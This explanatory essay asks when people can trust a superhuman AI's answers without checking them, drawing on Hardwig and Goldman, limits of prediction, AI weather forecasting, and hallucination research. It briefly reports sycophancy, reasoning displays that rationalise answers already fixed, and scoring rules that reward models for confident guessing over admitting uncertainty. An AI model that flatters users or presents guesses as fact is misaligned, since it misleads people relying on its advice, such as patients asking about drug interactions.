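# Trusting a superhuman AI's expertise without verification, and keeping its uncertainty visible

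## What trusting an expert without checking involves

Trusting an expert without checking means accepting a conclusion because of who gave it, without independently testing whether it is right. Patients trust doctors this way, as drivers do mechanics. Philosophers in epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief, have mostly examined such trust in human experts. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now answer many questions people used to take to a specialist, and in some fields they answer more accurately than specialists do. They also make mistakes, and a reader without training often cannot tell which answers are wrong.

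Suppose a woman with no medical training takes a daily tablet for an uncommon heart-rhythm disorder. A clinic prescribes her an antifungal, and she asks an AI system whether the two drugs are safe together. The system replies that they are, at half the usual antifungal dose, and adds a paragraph about liver enzymes. Few patients have taken these drugs together. She cannot judge the answer, nor the paragraph about enzymes, which she lacks the training to follow.

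### What the words mean

Superhuman expertise in a field means outperforming its best human practitioners on a stated measure. The measure matters because it may barely test some parts of the field. For example, an AI system may beat every pharmacologist on an exam about drug interactions that has hardly any questions about rare ones. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001), an article on how laypeople can choose between specialists who disagree, defines an expert as someone with a large number of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions there. An AI system can meet a version of this definition if stored information may stand in for beliefs.

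Verifying an answer means establishing that it is right without relying on the word of whoever gave it. The woman doesn't verify the AI's answer by asking whether it is sure. If a pharmacist finds the pair in a reference work, the pharmacist has verified the answer, and the woman now depends on the pharmacist.

Relying on an answer means acting on it in a way that goes wrong if the answer is wrong. She relies on the AI when she swallows the second tablet. Trust, as many philosophers use the word, requires more. In *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen (2023) uses the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trusting, which leaves a person open to betrayal, and merely relying, which leaves them open only to disappointment. In this "thick" sense, it is appropriate to trust only an agent that can answer for its choices. Koskinen also describes thinner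 notions. In one of them, trusting something means believing that it is worth relying on and that one is entitled to rely on it. People who speak of trusting an AI may mean only this.

Deference means adopting a source's conclusion because the source holds it. A person can rely on a source without deferring to it. If the AI had warned the woman against the antifungal, she could have followed the warning as a precaution while still doubting it. Philosophers disagree about how far deference should go, and in particular about whether an authority's conclusion should replace a person's own reasons or be added to them.

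### Why people trust without checking

Very few people verify much of what they believe. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) begins with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, because there is too much of it and a good deal is accessible only to people with long training.

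Such beliefs can still be rational, in his account, because a layperson can have good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons for the claim. The layperson's reasons are that the expert has carried out the inquiry the claim requires, and they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. A chain of such appeals therefore has to end with someone who has the evidence.

Hardwig holds that a layperson can rationally believe an expert even if she hasn't done the inquiry, could never do it, and can't weigh or even understand its results. He offers himself as an example: having struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus, he doubts that he could ever possess the evidence for relativity. He argues that if such beliefs were irrational, most beliefs in any complex society would be too, and people would become less rational as their society learned more.

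Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them told him that the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting data, and that many of the authors would not know how a given number in the article came about. Someone who asks one expert about another ends up depending on both.

Hardwig concludes from this that a rational layperson usually defers to the expert. She may raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can say whether it is a good one. The main exception is that she may refuse to defer if she suspects that the expert has a stake in the outcome, is lying or is covering for colleagues. These suspicions matter more when she raises them than when a fellow specialist does, because the specialist can find the bias by testing the argument itself.

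Goldman disagrees with Hardwig that this reliance is blind, because a novice who lacks the expert's reasons may still collect evidence about the expert, some of it good. Whether the woman with two prescriptions can collect any such evidence about her AI system is therefore a practical question.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence, applied to an AI

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who can judge expertise (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. His novice must choose between two specialists who contradict each other, like a juror with two expert witnesses. The woman has only one answer and nothing to compare it with, so she starts with less evidence than the juror.

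An expert's arguments are of little use to a novice who cannot check them, because their premises are largely what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The novice can still observe how the expert performs in a debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a reply, Goldman takes that as a fair but inconclusive sign that the first has greater expertise. He is warier of speed and smoothness, which a witness can acquire through coaching. AI systems produce quick, smooth prose whether or not the content is right. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt, 2026) cites earlier research in which users treated fluent, confident presentation as a sign of credibility even when it did not reflect accuracy or support. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI-mediated financial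 advice, concludes that a professional style can improve how people rate advice but should not substitute for evidence of expertise.

The stated reasons may also have little to do with how the AI produced its answer. According to *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, the reasoning that current models display can be a plausible-sounding explanation for an output that was already determined. The paragraph about liver enzymes could be sound pharmacology and still have played no part in producing the advice on dose. Signs such as hesitation and self-doubt help people notice when a human expert is failing. A model can write that it is unsure, though the words may not correspond to any real uncertainty, so *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) overstates the point in claiming that AI systems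 lack such signs.

Agreement is cheap to obtain from AI systems and hard to value. Goldman works out its worth with probabilities. The weight of one expert's endorsement is a ratio: how likely the expert is to endorse the claim if it is true, divided by how likely the expert is to endorse it if it is false. For two experts, X and Y, the combined weight is

[P(X endorses | true) / P(X endorses | false)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, true) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, false)]

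Suppose expert X endorses 90% of true claims of some type and 30% of false ones. X's endorsement then triples the odds that a claim is true, which raises an even chance to 75%. If a second expert, Y, judges independently and equally well, Y's endorsement triples the odds again, to 9 to 1, and the chance rises to 90%. If Y only repeats what X says, the chance stays at 75%. Goldman shows that Y's agreement also adds nothing when Y is an imperfect copy, as long as Y follows X as readily on false claims as on true ones. Asking the same question of three AI products built on one model comes close to this case, and models from different companies can share errors too.

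AI systems mostly lack credentials. A degree or licence means that established members of a profession found the holder competent in the methods they regard as basic. An AI system's closest equivalent is a set of test results, which are only as good as the tests. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a proposal for building expert judgement into automated evaluations, notes that regulators can require an evaluation but rarely have the specialist knowledge to design and validate its criteria. Marchal and colleagues want agreed thresholds of competence for each domain before developers deploy a system widely. If there were a threshold for drug interactions, the woman could ask whether the system met it.

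A novice can still look for evidence of interests and biases, but has to look in different places than with a human expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. Lange suggests that AI systems may have fewer conflicts of interest than human experts because they operate without social or economic pressure. The system itself collects no fee, but the company that trains and sells it has commercial interests, and training can leave a system inclined to tell users what they already believe, a failing known as sycophancy. Even if it has no interests of its own, a model that has learned from a literature as lopsided as the one in the cancer study may reproduce the slant. Goldman thought a bias across a whole field was harder for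 a novice to detect than a bias in one person, and the woman sees neither the developer's incentives nor the literature when she reads her answer.

Track record holds up best, and Goldman suspects it is the best source of evidence a novice has. He argues that a novice can eventually grade answers she couldn't judge when they were given, because a claim that only experts can judge at one time may be plain to everybody later. Hardly anyone today could say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a patient who recovers gains evidence about the expertise of a doctor who picked one medicine out of tens of thousands. This kind of evidence is in one respect better for AI systems than for people, because a tester can put thousands of questions to a model and score the replies, whereas a juror cannot obtain a witness's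 record.

This method is hard to apply to the woman's question. If she takes both drugs and stays well, she learns little, because most people might stay well on a combination that badly harms a few. If the system had told her not to combine them, she would never have found out whether it was right. A record also applies to only one version of a system, and developers often replace versions.

### Competence and honesty

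A source that gives a right answer is usually both competent and honest. It is competent if it can reach the right answer, and honest if it gives the answer it has the best grounds for and admits where those grounds run out. A source can have one quality without the other. A sincere amateur can give bad advice about drugs, and so can a first-rate pharmacologist paid by the manufacturer. Koskinen draws the same distinction for scientists, who rely on their colleagues' skill and must also trust them not to fabricate or plagiarise.

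Psychologists measure competence and honesty separately. The Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a questionnaire by Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme, has separate groups of items for expertise, integrity and benevolence. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) used it to have participants rate advisers who drew up course schedules, with different items for competence and honesty. These ratings record impressions, so an adviser can score well on both without deserving it.

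Calling a machine honest may seem odd if honesty requires intentions. Karnatak and colleagues avoid this problem by judging systems on how their outputs function, without claiming that the systems know or believe anything. Marchal and colleagues take a similar approach. They also adopt the idea, from a later article by Hardwig, that well-placed trust needs a speaker who is truthful and recognises the limits of their own expertise.

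Koskinen has a stricter standard, which requires someone who understands the work and can answer for it. Engineers meet that standard for the people who cross their bridges. With many AI systems nobody does, including the developers, because the computation is too fast and complex for any person to follow. So nobody can take fully informed responsibility for the result. This argument concerns thick trust among scientists, and a patient who wants a correct answer can manage with less. But she does give up the peer review, professional incentives and penalties for dishonesty that back a human expert's word. A pharmacist who invents an answer, for example, can lose a licence.

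The distinction affects what greater capability can fix. If the AI misjudged the drug pair because it lacked data, a more knowledgeable version should do better. But if it gave a comforting answer because training had rewarded such answers, more knowledge might only make its comforting answers more convincing.

### The system, the single answer and the process

Someone who is right to trust a system overall can still be wrong to trust a particular answer from it. Suppose a system answers 980 of 1,000 drug questions correctly, 50 of the 1,000 concern rare interactions, and 15 of its 20 errors fall among those 50. It is right 98% of the time overall, but only 70% of the time on questions about rare interactions, like the woman's. Karnatak and colleagues argue that a source can be reliable on average and still fail to identify where it is unreliable. They want to know when reliance on a particular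 output is warranted rather than merely induced by an interface. If a user accepts an answer because it looks official and the answer is correct, the user has been lucky.

*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) offers a way to grade the support for a single recommendation from a large language model, an AI system that produces text. A recommendation may have no support in the situation at hand, support only in some more specific versions of that situation, support in all of them, or support that also extends beyond the situation. Advice that holds for adults with healthy kidneys and fails for everyone else would have partial support. The woman would need to know about that limit, which an unqualified "yes" conceals.

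A user can also check either the answer itself, as the pharmacist does with the reference work, or the process that produced it, including how the system performs under test, where it breaks down, and what sources it drew on. Checking the process takes more work at first but then covers many answers. People come to accept a calculator's results this way, without redoing the sums, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) treats such acceptance as legitimate where people sufficiently understand what the technology can and cannot do. An ordinary user can learn a calculator's limits in an afternoon. Generative AI's limits are harder to learn because it fails unevenly, doing well on one task and badly on a similar one, and the user may get no sign of the change.

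Some philosophers think testing can justify relying on a process even when nobody can see how it works. Koskinen discusses Durán and Formanek's proposal that scientists may rely on opaque simulations if verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge together show that the results are consistently reliable. Marchal and colleagues expect evaluation to move in this direction wherever AI systems come to know more than people do. Without known correct answers to compare against, evaluators would look at whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and internally consistent. Both approaches can still lead people to accept wrong answers, because a reliable process sometimes errs and a consistent argument can start from a false premise.

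A novice seldom runs such tests herself. She depends on whoever did, which returns her to Hardwig's chain, with a machine at one end. She should want more evidence from that chain when an error would do her more harm. A record good enough for choosing a cough sweet may be far too weak for halving the dose of an antifungal. The question is therefore which answers a person may accept without checking, at what stakes and on what evidence.

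## The difference between knowing more and knowing everything

Omniscience means knowing every truth. An AI system could outperform the best specialists in every field and still fall far short of omniscience. Real systems make avoidable mistakes, but even one that made none could not answer many questions.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object at one instant, and that could analyse all of it. Nothing would be uncertain to it, and it would see the future as clearly as the past. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares this intellect with a superintelligence that has unlimited thinking power, memory and computing power but is still subject to the laws of physics. Unlike Laplace's intellect, the superintelligence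 has to measure where things are, and no instrument is perfect.

Irreducible uncertainty is the uncertainty that would remain after the best possible reasoning about the obtainable evidence. The obtainable evidence can change. A new instrument or a blood test may settle a question that no amount of further thought could.

### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. AI Impacts illustrates this with a simplified pinball table on which a ball bounces without friction between three round disks. Each disk has a radius of 2 cm, and the gap between any two is 5 cm. The player wants to keep the ball bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

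To see how uncertainty grows, imagine two balls launched on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. The disk is curved, so the balls strike it at points where the surface faces in slightly different directions, at least d/R apart in angle. A bounce doubles that difference, and the paths separate at an angle of at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

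2L/R × d = (2 × 5 cm / 2 cm) × d = 5d

The uncertainty therefore grows about fivefold with every bounce, and after 12 bounces by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the diameter of an atom, has become about 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disk. If one ball hits the next disk in the centre, the other misses it.

More intelligence wouldn't help, because the geometry is already simple. Better measurement helps only a little. Measuring the starting position 1,000 times more finely extends the prediction by about four bounces, since four bounces multiply an error by 625. Heninger and Johnson describe this as a logarithmic return on precision.

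AI Impacts treats the size of an atom as the finest precision possible, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object's position and velocity can both be defined. For something as heavy as a pinball, the principle alone would allow much finer precision, so the 12-bounce limit is not a law of nature. But even ten million times more precision would add only about ten bounces.

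Chaos may also limit predictions about people. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023), chaotic activity in neurons typically amplifies errors in less than a second, so the neurons in a simulated brain would soon stop matching those in the original. It is less clear how much this affects behaviour. Heninger and Johnson consider the question of whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic to be partly unsolved.

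### Missing evidence

Many truths have left no trace that anyone could examine, such as how many birds landed on the Colosseum on a particular morning in the year 200. Others are private, like a doubt that somebody has never mentioned. Still others are not yet settled, such as who will win an election in 20 years.

The woman with the heart-rhythm tablet has a similar problem, because few patients have taken her two drugs together. If nobody recorded what happened to them, the AI system has no results to draw on, however much it has read. It can still reason from what each drug does in the liver, but how far a very capable reasoner could get this way from little data is disputed.

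*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses a short story to argue that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from very little data. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second, and the message stops after about a month and a half, at some four million bits. Over the following decades, humanity's best scientists use this message and a few later ones to work out the physics of the senders' universe. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his observations very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

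Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data, but argues that it is much higher than people assume. One bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability, so 20 bits can at best pick out one possibility from about a million equally likely ones. Evidence also provides no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

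titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, replied in 2023 that most of the information in a video of an apple is useless for this purpose. The first few frames would teach a superintelligence a great deal, for example that objects exist in three dimensions and can accelerate. After that the returns fall quickly, because the 21st frame contains little that the first 20 did not.

The video also lacks the most important evidence for a theory of gravity. titotal estimates that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. Henry Cavendish had to build a balance with very heavy balls and shield it from draughts to measure such a small force between objects. A webcam shows apples falling side by side without moving towards each other, which seems to count against the idea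 that masses attract.

Many other theories would fit the video equally well. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. To explain the fall by gravity, the superintelligence would have to suppose that an object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple was out of view. titotal illustrated the problem with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics whose code contained no law of gravity.

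The two writers are partly answering different questions, so both can be right. Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would think of general relativity, while titotal mainly argues that it could not give the theory much probability. Einstein started from the idea that gravity feels the same as acceleration in a spaceship, which is one of titotal's rival explanations. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, also treats general relativity as a discovery made when observations were scarce, although he argues that today's generative AI lacks the mechanism to invent such explanations.

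titotal's question matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer. A very capable system might list every way an antifungal could interfere with a heart drug, including some no pharmacologist has thought of, but it would still need evidence to tell which ones actually happen.

### Limits of computation

A reasoner can also have all the evidence and still be unable to work out the answer. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts that it will stop and stops if the checker predicts that it will run forever. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so it cannot exist. Mathematicians call such a problem undecidable.

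For example, a program could go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it found one that was not the sum of two primes. Anyone who knew whether this program stops would know whether Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is true. Turing's proof means that an AI system, being a program itself, cannot have a method that correctly answers every question of this type, though the proof doesn't rule out answering this one.

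Other problems have a method that always works but takes far too long, and computer scientists call these intractable. In chess, both players see the whole board and chance plays no part. Computers have played it better than the best humans since 1997. But a computer that checked every position to find out whether White can force a win would have to examine roughly 10⁴⁴ of them, which would take more than a billion billion years at a billion billion positions per second. There may be a shortcut for the standard board, but mathematicians have proved that on larger and larger boards, the work needed for perfect play grows exponentially whatever the method.

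Forecasting can run into the same difficulty. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses the argument that looking further ahead takes exponentially more computation as well as more measurements. If events can go three ways at each step, there are about 59,000 possible sequences after ten steps and about 3.5 billion after 20. A better forecaster can ignore unlikely sequences, but has to be right about which ones are unlikely.

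### Predictions that change what people do

Unlike the weather, people may act differently when they hear a forecast about themselves. Suppose a man is told which hand he is about to raise, and always raises the other one. No prediction announced to him can be correct, even if the predictor understands him perfectly. The predictor could still write down the correct answer and show it to him afterwards.

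A predictor can sometimes account for how people react to its forecast. For example, when a traffic app announces that a share x of drivers will take a bridge, the share who actually take it might be 0.9 − 0.6x. If the app announces 90%, many drivers avoid the bridge and only 36% use it. If it announces 36%, about 68% use it. The forecast is correct only when x = 0.9 − 0.6x, which gives about 56%. To calculate this, the app's developers would need to know how drivers respond to forecasts, which is harder to find out than how many cars usually cross.

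Financial markets are harder to predict because traders make money by reacting to what they learn. If traders learn that a share will rise next week, they buy it today, and the rise comes early. AI Impacts suggests treating markets as "anti-inductive", meaning that people look for patterns and respond to the ones they find. An opponent can also choose to be unpredictable. Nobody can expect to win more than a third of rock-paper-scissors rounds against a player who picks each move by rolling a die.

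People's reactions to predictions also distort track records. If a trusted AI system announces that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and cause the failure, which will make the system look more knowledgeable than it was. If people instead heed a warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm.

### Useful answers without exact predictions

Many goals don't depend on predicting chaotic details. Professional pinball players rarely try to foresee a long series of bounces. AI Impacts describes how they catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that score well and return the ball to them, avoiding the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. Engineers can design a drainage system for a town without knowing the date of the next storm. People can also adjust their plans as they go, which requires only short predictions, repeated often.

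People can often predict the statistics of a system even when they can't predict its path. No one can say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next spring, but weather records show how often it rains there at that time of year. Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such regularities. They also describe chaotic systems where this would fail, either because the statistics themselves change unpredictably or because the long-run pattern depends on how the system started.

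Good judgement can matter even where luck decides individual outcomes. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who give poker as an example. The best move reliably improves a player's chances but doesn't guarantee winning the hand. A superhuman adviser could be well worth following on such decisions and still often be wrong.

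### Has the two-week limit on weather forecasts moved?

Some supposed limits on what can be predicted are only limits of one method. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an old estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. AI weather models now do it with about 40 years, and they beat the best physics-based models on many common measures. The old estimate assumed that forecasters would search the records for days that closely resembled the present. Neural networks learn more general rules about how weather develops and need far less data.

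Meteorologists have long believed that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace this figure to a 1966 report, in which errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. They argue that the true limit is at least twice as long.

The researchers used GraphCast, an AI model that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared them with the weather that followed. They then repeatedly adjusted each forecast's starting description of the atmosphere to reduce the error. This lowered the average error at ten days by 86%. In 61 forecasts adjusted over a longer period, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days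 by a standard measure, and some skill remained at 33 days.

The method requires data on the weather that followed, so these were not real forecasts. Vonich and Hakim have no way of finding such starting conditions in advance. They also used a coarse version of GraphCast, so their result applies only to large weather systems, not to whether a particular town gets a thunderstorm.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, its error at day four, where the benefit was greatest, fell by 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a 2026 follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, they adjusted GraphCast instead of the starting conditions, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount.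 They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting conditions only if it helped both models. This narrowed the gap between the two models' improvements from 64% to 10%. The original adjustments had probably compensated for some of GraphCast's faults as well as for errors in the weather data.

AI models may also be easier to predict than the real atmosphere. In the standard theory of the atmosphere, very small errors grow extremely fast and spread to larger scales, which is known as the butterfly effect. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent AI weather models and found that they reproduce this rapid early growth poorly. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast movements of air. They compared versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful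 forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small errors grew more like they do in a physics-based simulation, and forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

Vonich and Hakim interpret the missing butterfly effect differently, suggesting that small errors may have little influence on large weather systems in the real atmosphere too. In their favour, the adjusted forecasts matched a record of real weather and not just another simulation. Their result makes the two-week limit less certain but doesn't establish a new one.

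Forecasters working in real time have made slower progress. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs a competition for AI forecasts of the weather several weeks ahead. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) explains that current conditions and slower-changing influences are of limited help at this range. After the first two rounds, ECMWF's *Newsletter #187* reported that historical averages were still hard to beat three to four weeks ahead. By *Newsletter #188*, more teams were beating those averages.

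### Wide probabilities and room for improvement

On some questions, anyone should spread probability widely across the possible answers. If it rains in Leeds on 40% of days in early April, a good answer about one such day next year is close to 40%, whether it comes from an almanac or the most capable AI system. An answer of 95% without some special source of information is a sign of overconfidence, and testers can look for this fault by asking questions whose answers nobody could know.

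But these limits do not show that people are already close to the best possible performance. AI Impacts compares tic-tac-toe, which most people learn to play perfectly as children, with pinball, where nobody can plan far ahead in the chaotic part of the table. Chess lies between them. Even the best humans play it far from perfectly, and it is regular enough that a machine can do much better. Without evidence about a particular task, we have no reason to assume that it resembles pinball.

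Research on political forecasting shows why such evidence is needed. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* describes a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein concluded that the task was impossible. But in a later forecasting tournament with shorter-range questions, the best participants beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the other participants were 100 days ahead. Most forecasters were therefore well below the limit of possible accuracy on those questions, even if nobody can say much about politics decades from now.

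AI Impacts makes a similar concession about its own argument. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman have proposed that people helped by narrower AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because detailed prediction matters less for long-term goals. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, arguing that chaos may make the gap in ability smaller than people expect, but not close to zero.

The woman's AI system could therefore understand the chemistry of her two drugs far better than her pharmacist does. But if nobody has recorded how often the combination harms patients like her, the system should still give her a wide range for that risk.

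## Why very capable systems still make errors

AI systems also give wrong answers to questions that somebody has already settled, and to questions where they could have said they didn't know. These errors are avoidable, unlike a failed forecast of next spring's weather. They persist even in the most capable systems, and greater capability removes some of their causes much more easily than others.

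### Facts that rarely appear in the training text

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Answers like these are hallucinations, plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace them to both stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns the statistical patterns of a huge body of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to be more useful, and often to hallucinate less.

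Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can avoid errors by always writing "I don't know" or by only repeating documents from an error-free training text, but it then fails at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of the language as a whole.

The argument connects writing statements with judging them. Picture a test in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones, picked at random from all the plausible false statements. A language model can take this test because it assigns a probability to every statement. Let E be the number of plausible false statements, and let the model accept a statement whenever it gives it a probability above 1/E. The rate at which the model writes false statements then has a lower limit:

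writing error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, and δ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training text.

A model can misjudge statements in two ways. If it accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a probability above 1/E, so it will sometimes write it. Rejecting true statements can also lead it to write false ones. When δ is zero, the model gives the rejected statements as much total probability as the training text does. The true ones among them can take up at most V/E of this total, because each has a probability of 1/E or less, so the rest goes to false statements. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model that gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability could improve its training score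 by rescaling their probabilities.

For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is tiny. A name doesn't reveal a birthday, so a model that has never seen someone's birthday judges claims about it no better than chance, with an error rate of about one half. Its writing error under the formula is therefore close to 100%.

To estimate how often a model will be in this position, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them concern people whose birthday it gives only once. If one more statement arrived from the same source, the chance that it concerned somebody new would be about 20%. The people who appear once therefore indicate how many others the text has missed. A pretrained model should get at least roughly that share of birthdays wrong. If s is the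 share of facts that appear once, N is the number of training examples and E is now the number of wrong answers to a single question, the lower limit is

error ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. In this example it comes to 20% − 0.5% − 1.5% = 18%, less any miscalibration. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears so often.

Reasoning can fix some errors, though it can't recover a fact, such as a person's birthday, that the training text leaves out. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. Language models process text in chunks of several letters, which makes individual letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D.

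The question about the antifungal and the heart drug falls between these cases. Better reasoning about the chemistry could show that the two drugs are likely to interfere, but how often the combination has harmed patients is more like a birthday, a fact the model has to learn from a source. If the only evidence is one case report, a model may fail to retain it and produce a plausible figure anyway.

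### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even guessing someone's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining.

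Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 right and 30 wrong. The second ranks higher, with a score of 70 to 60, although it made 30 false statements and the first made none. Developers who select and train models for high scores will tend to end up with models like the second. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its scoring guide, "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations.

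Access to a search engine reduces hallucinations, but when a search finds nothing conclusive, guessing still scores better than admitting uncertainty.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Abstaining scores zero. A model whose answer has a probability c of being right can then expect

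c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points for answering. This is above zero when c(1 − t) is greater than (1 − c)t. Subtracting the common term −ct from both sides leaves c > t, so answering pays only when confidence exceeds the threshold.

At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper mistakenly gives it as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.) A model with 80% confidence should answer because it would gain 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with 70% confidence would lose 0.2 points on average. At t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. The model with 80% confidence should then abstain because answering would lose it 1 point on average, while one with 95% confidence would gain half a point on average.

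Ideally, the penalty for an error would match the harm it does, but as Kalai and colleagues note, that harm depends on who is asking and why. A wrong answer about a film does very little harm. For a patient deciding whether to take two drugs together, a mistaken "yes" might be 99 times as bad as a correct answer is good, which would put the confidence threshold for answering at 99%. They therefore propose stating thresholds explicitly, even though the chosen values may be somewhat arbitrary. They also want these thresholds added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. Developers can also train a model to report its confidence directly, but this requires other methods.

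### What AA-Omniscience shows

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis that does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score ranges from −100 to 100, where zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. At its launch, the best models scored only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Soon afterwards, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached the highest accuracy up to then, 53%, with a hallucination rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

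Artificial Analysis calculates this rate using only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. The rate is the share of these on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining or giving a partial one. Gemini 3 Pro failed on about 47 of every 100 questions and gave a wrong answer to about 41 of those 47, so the rate does not mean that 88% of all its answers were false.

Artificial Analysis has since replaced the questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the new version, which has 3,000 questions and whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed these leaders:

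| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon, 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 48 | Claude Fable 5.1, 46 |
| Accuracy (best setting of each model) | Claude Fable 5.1, 68% | Claude Opus 5.5, 66% | |
| Hallucination rate (lower is better) | Gemini 4 Argon, 4% | Gemini 4 Carbon, 11% | Command A+, 14% |

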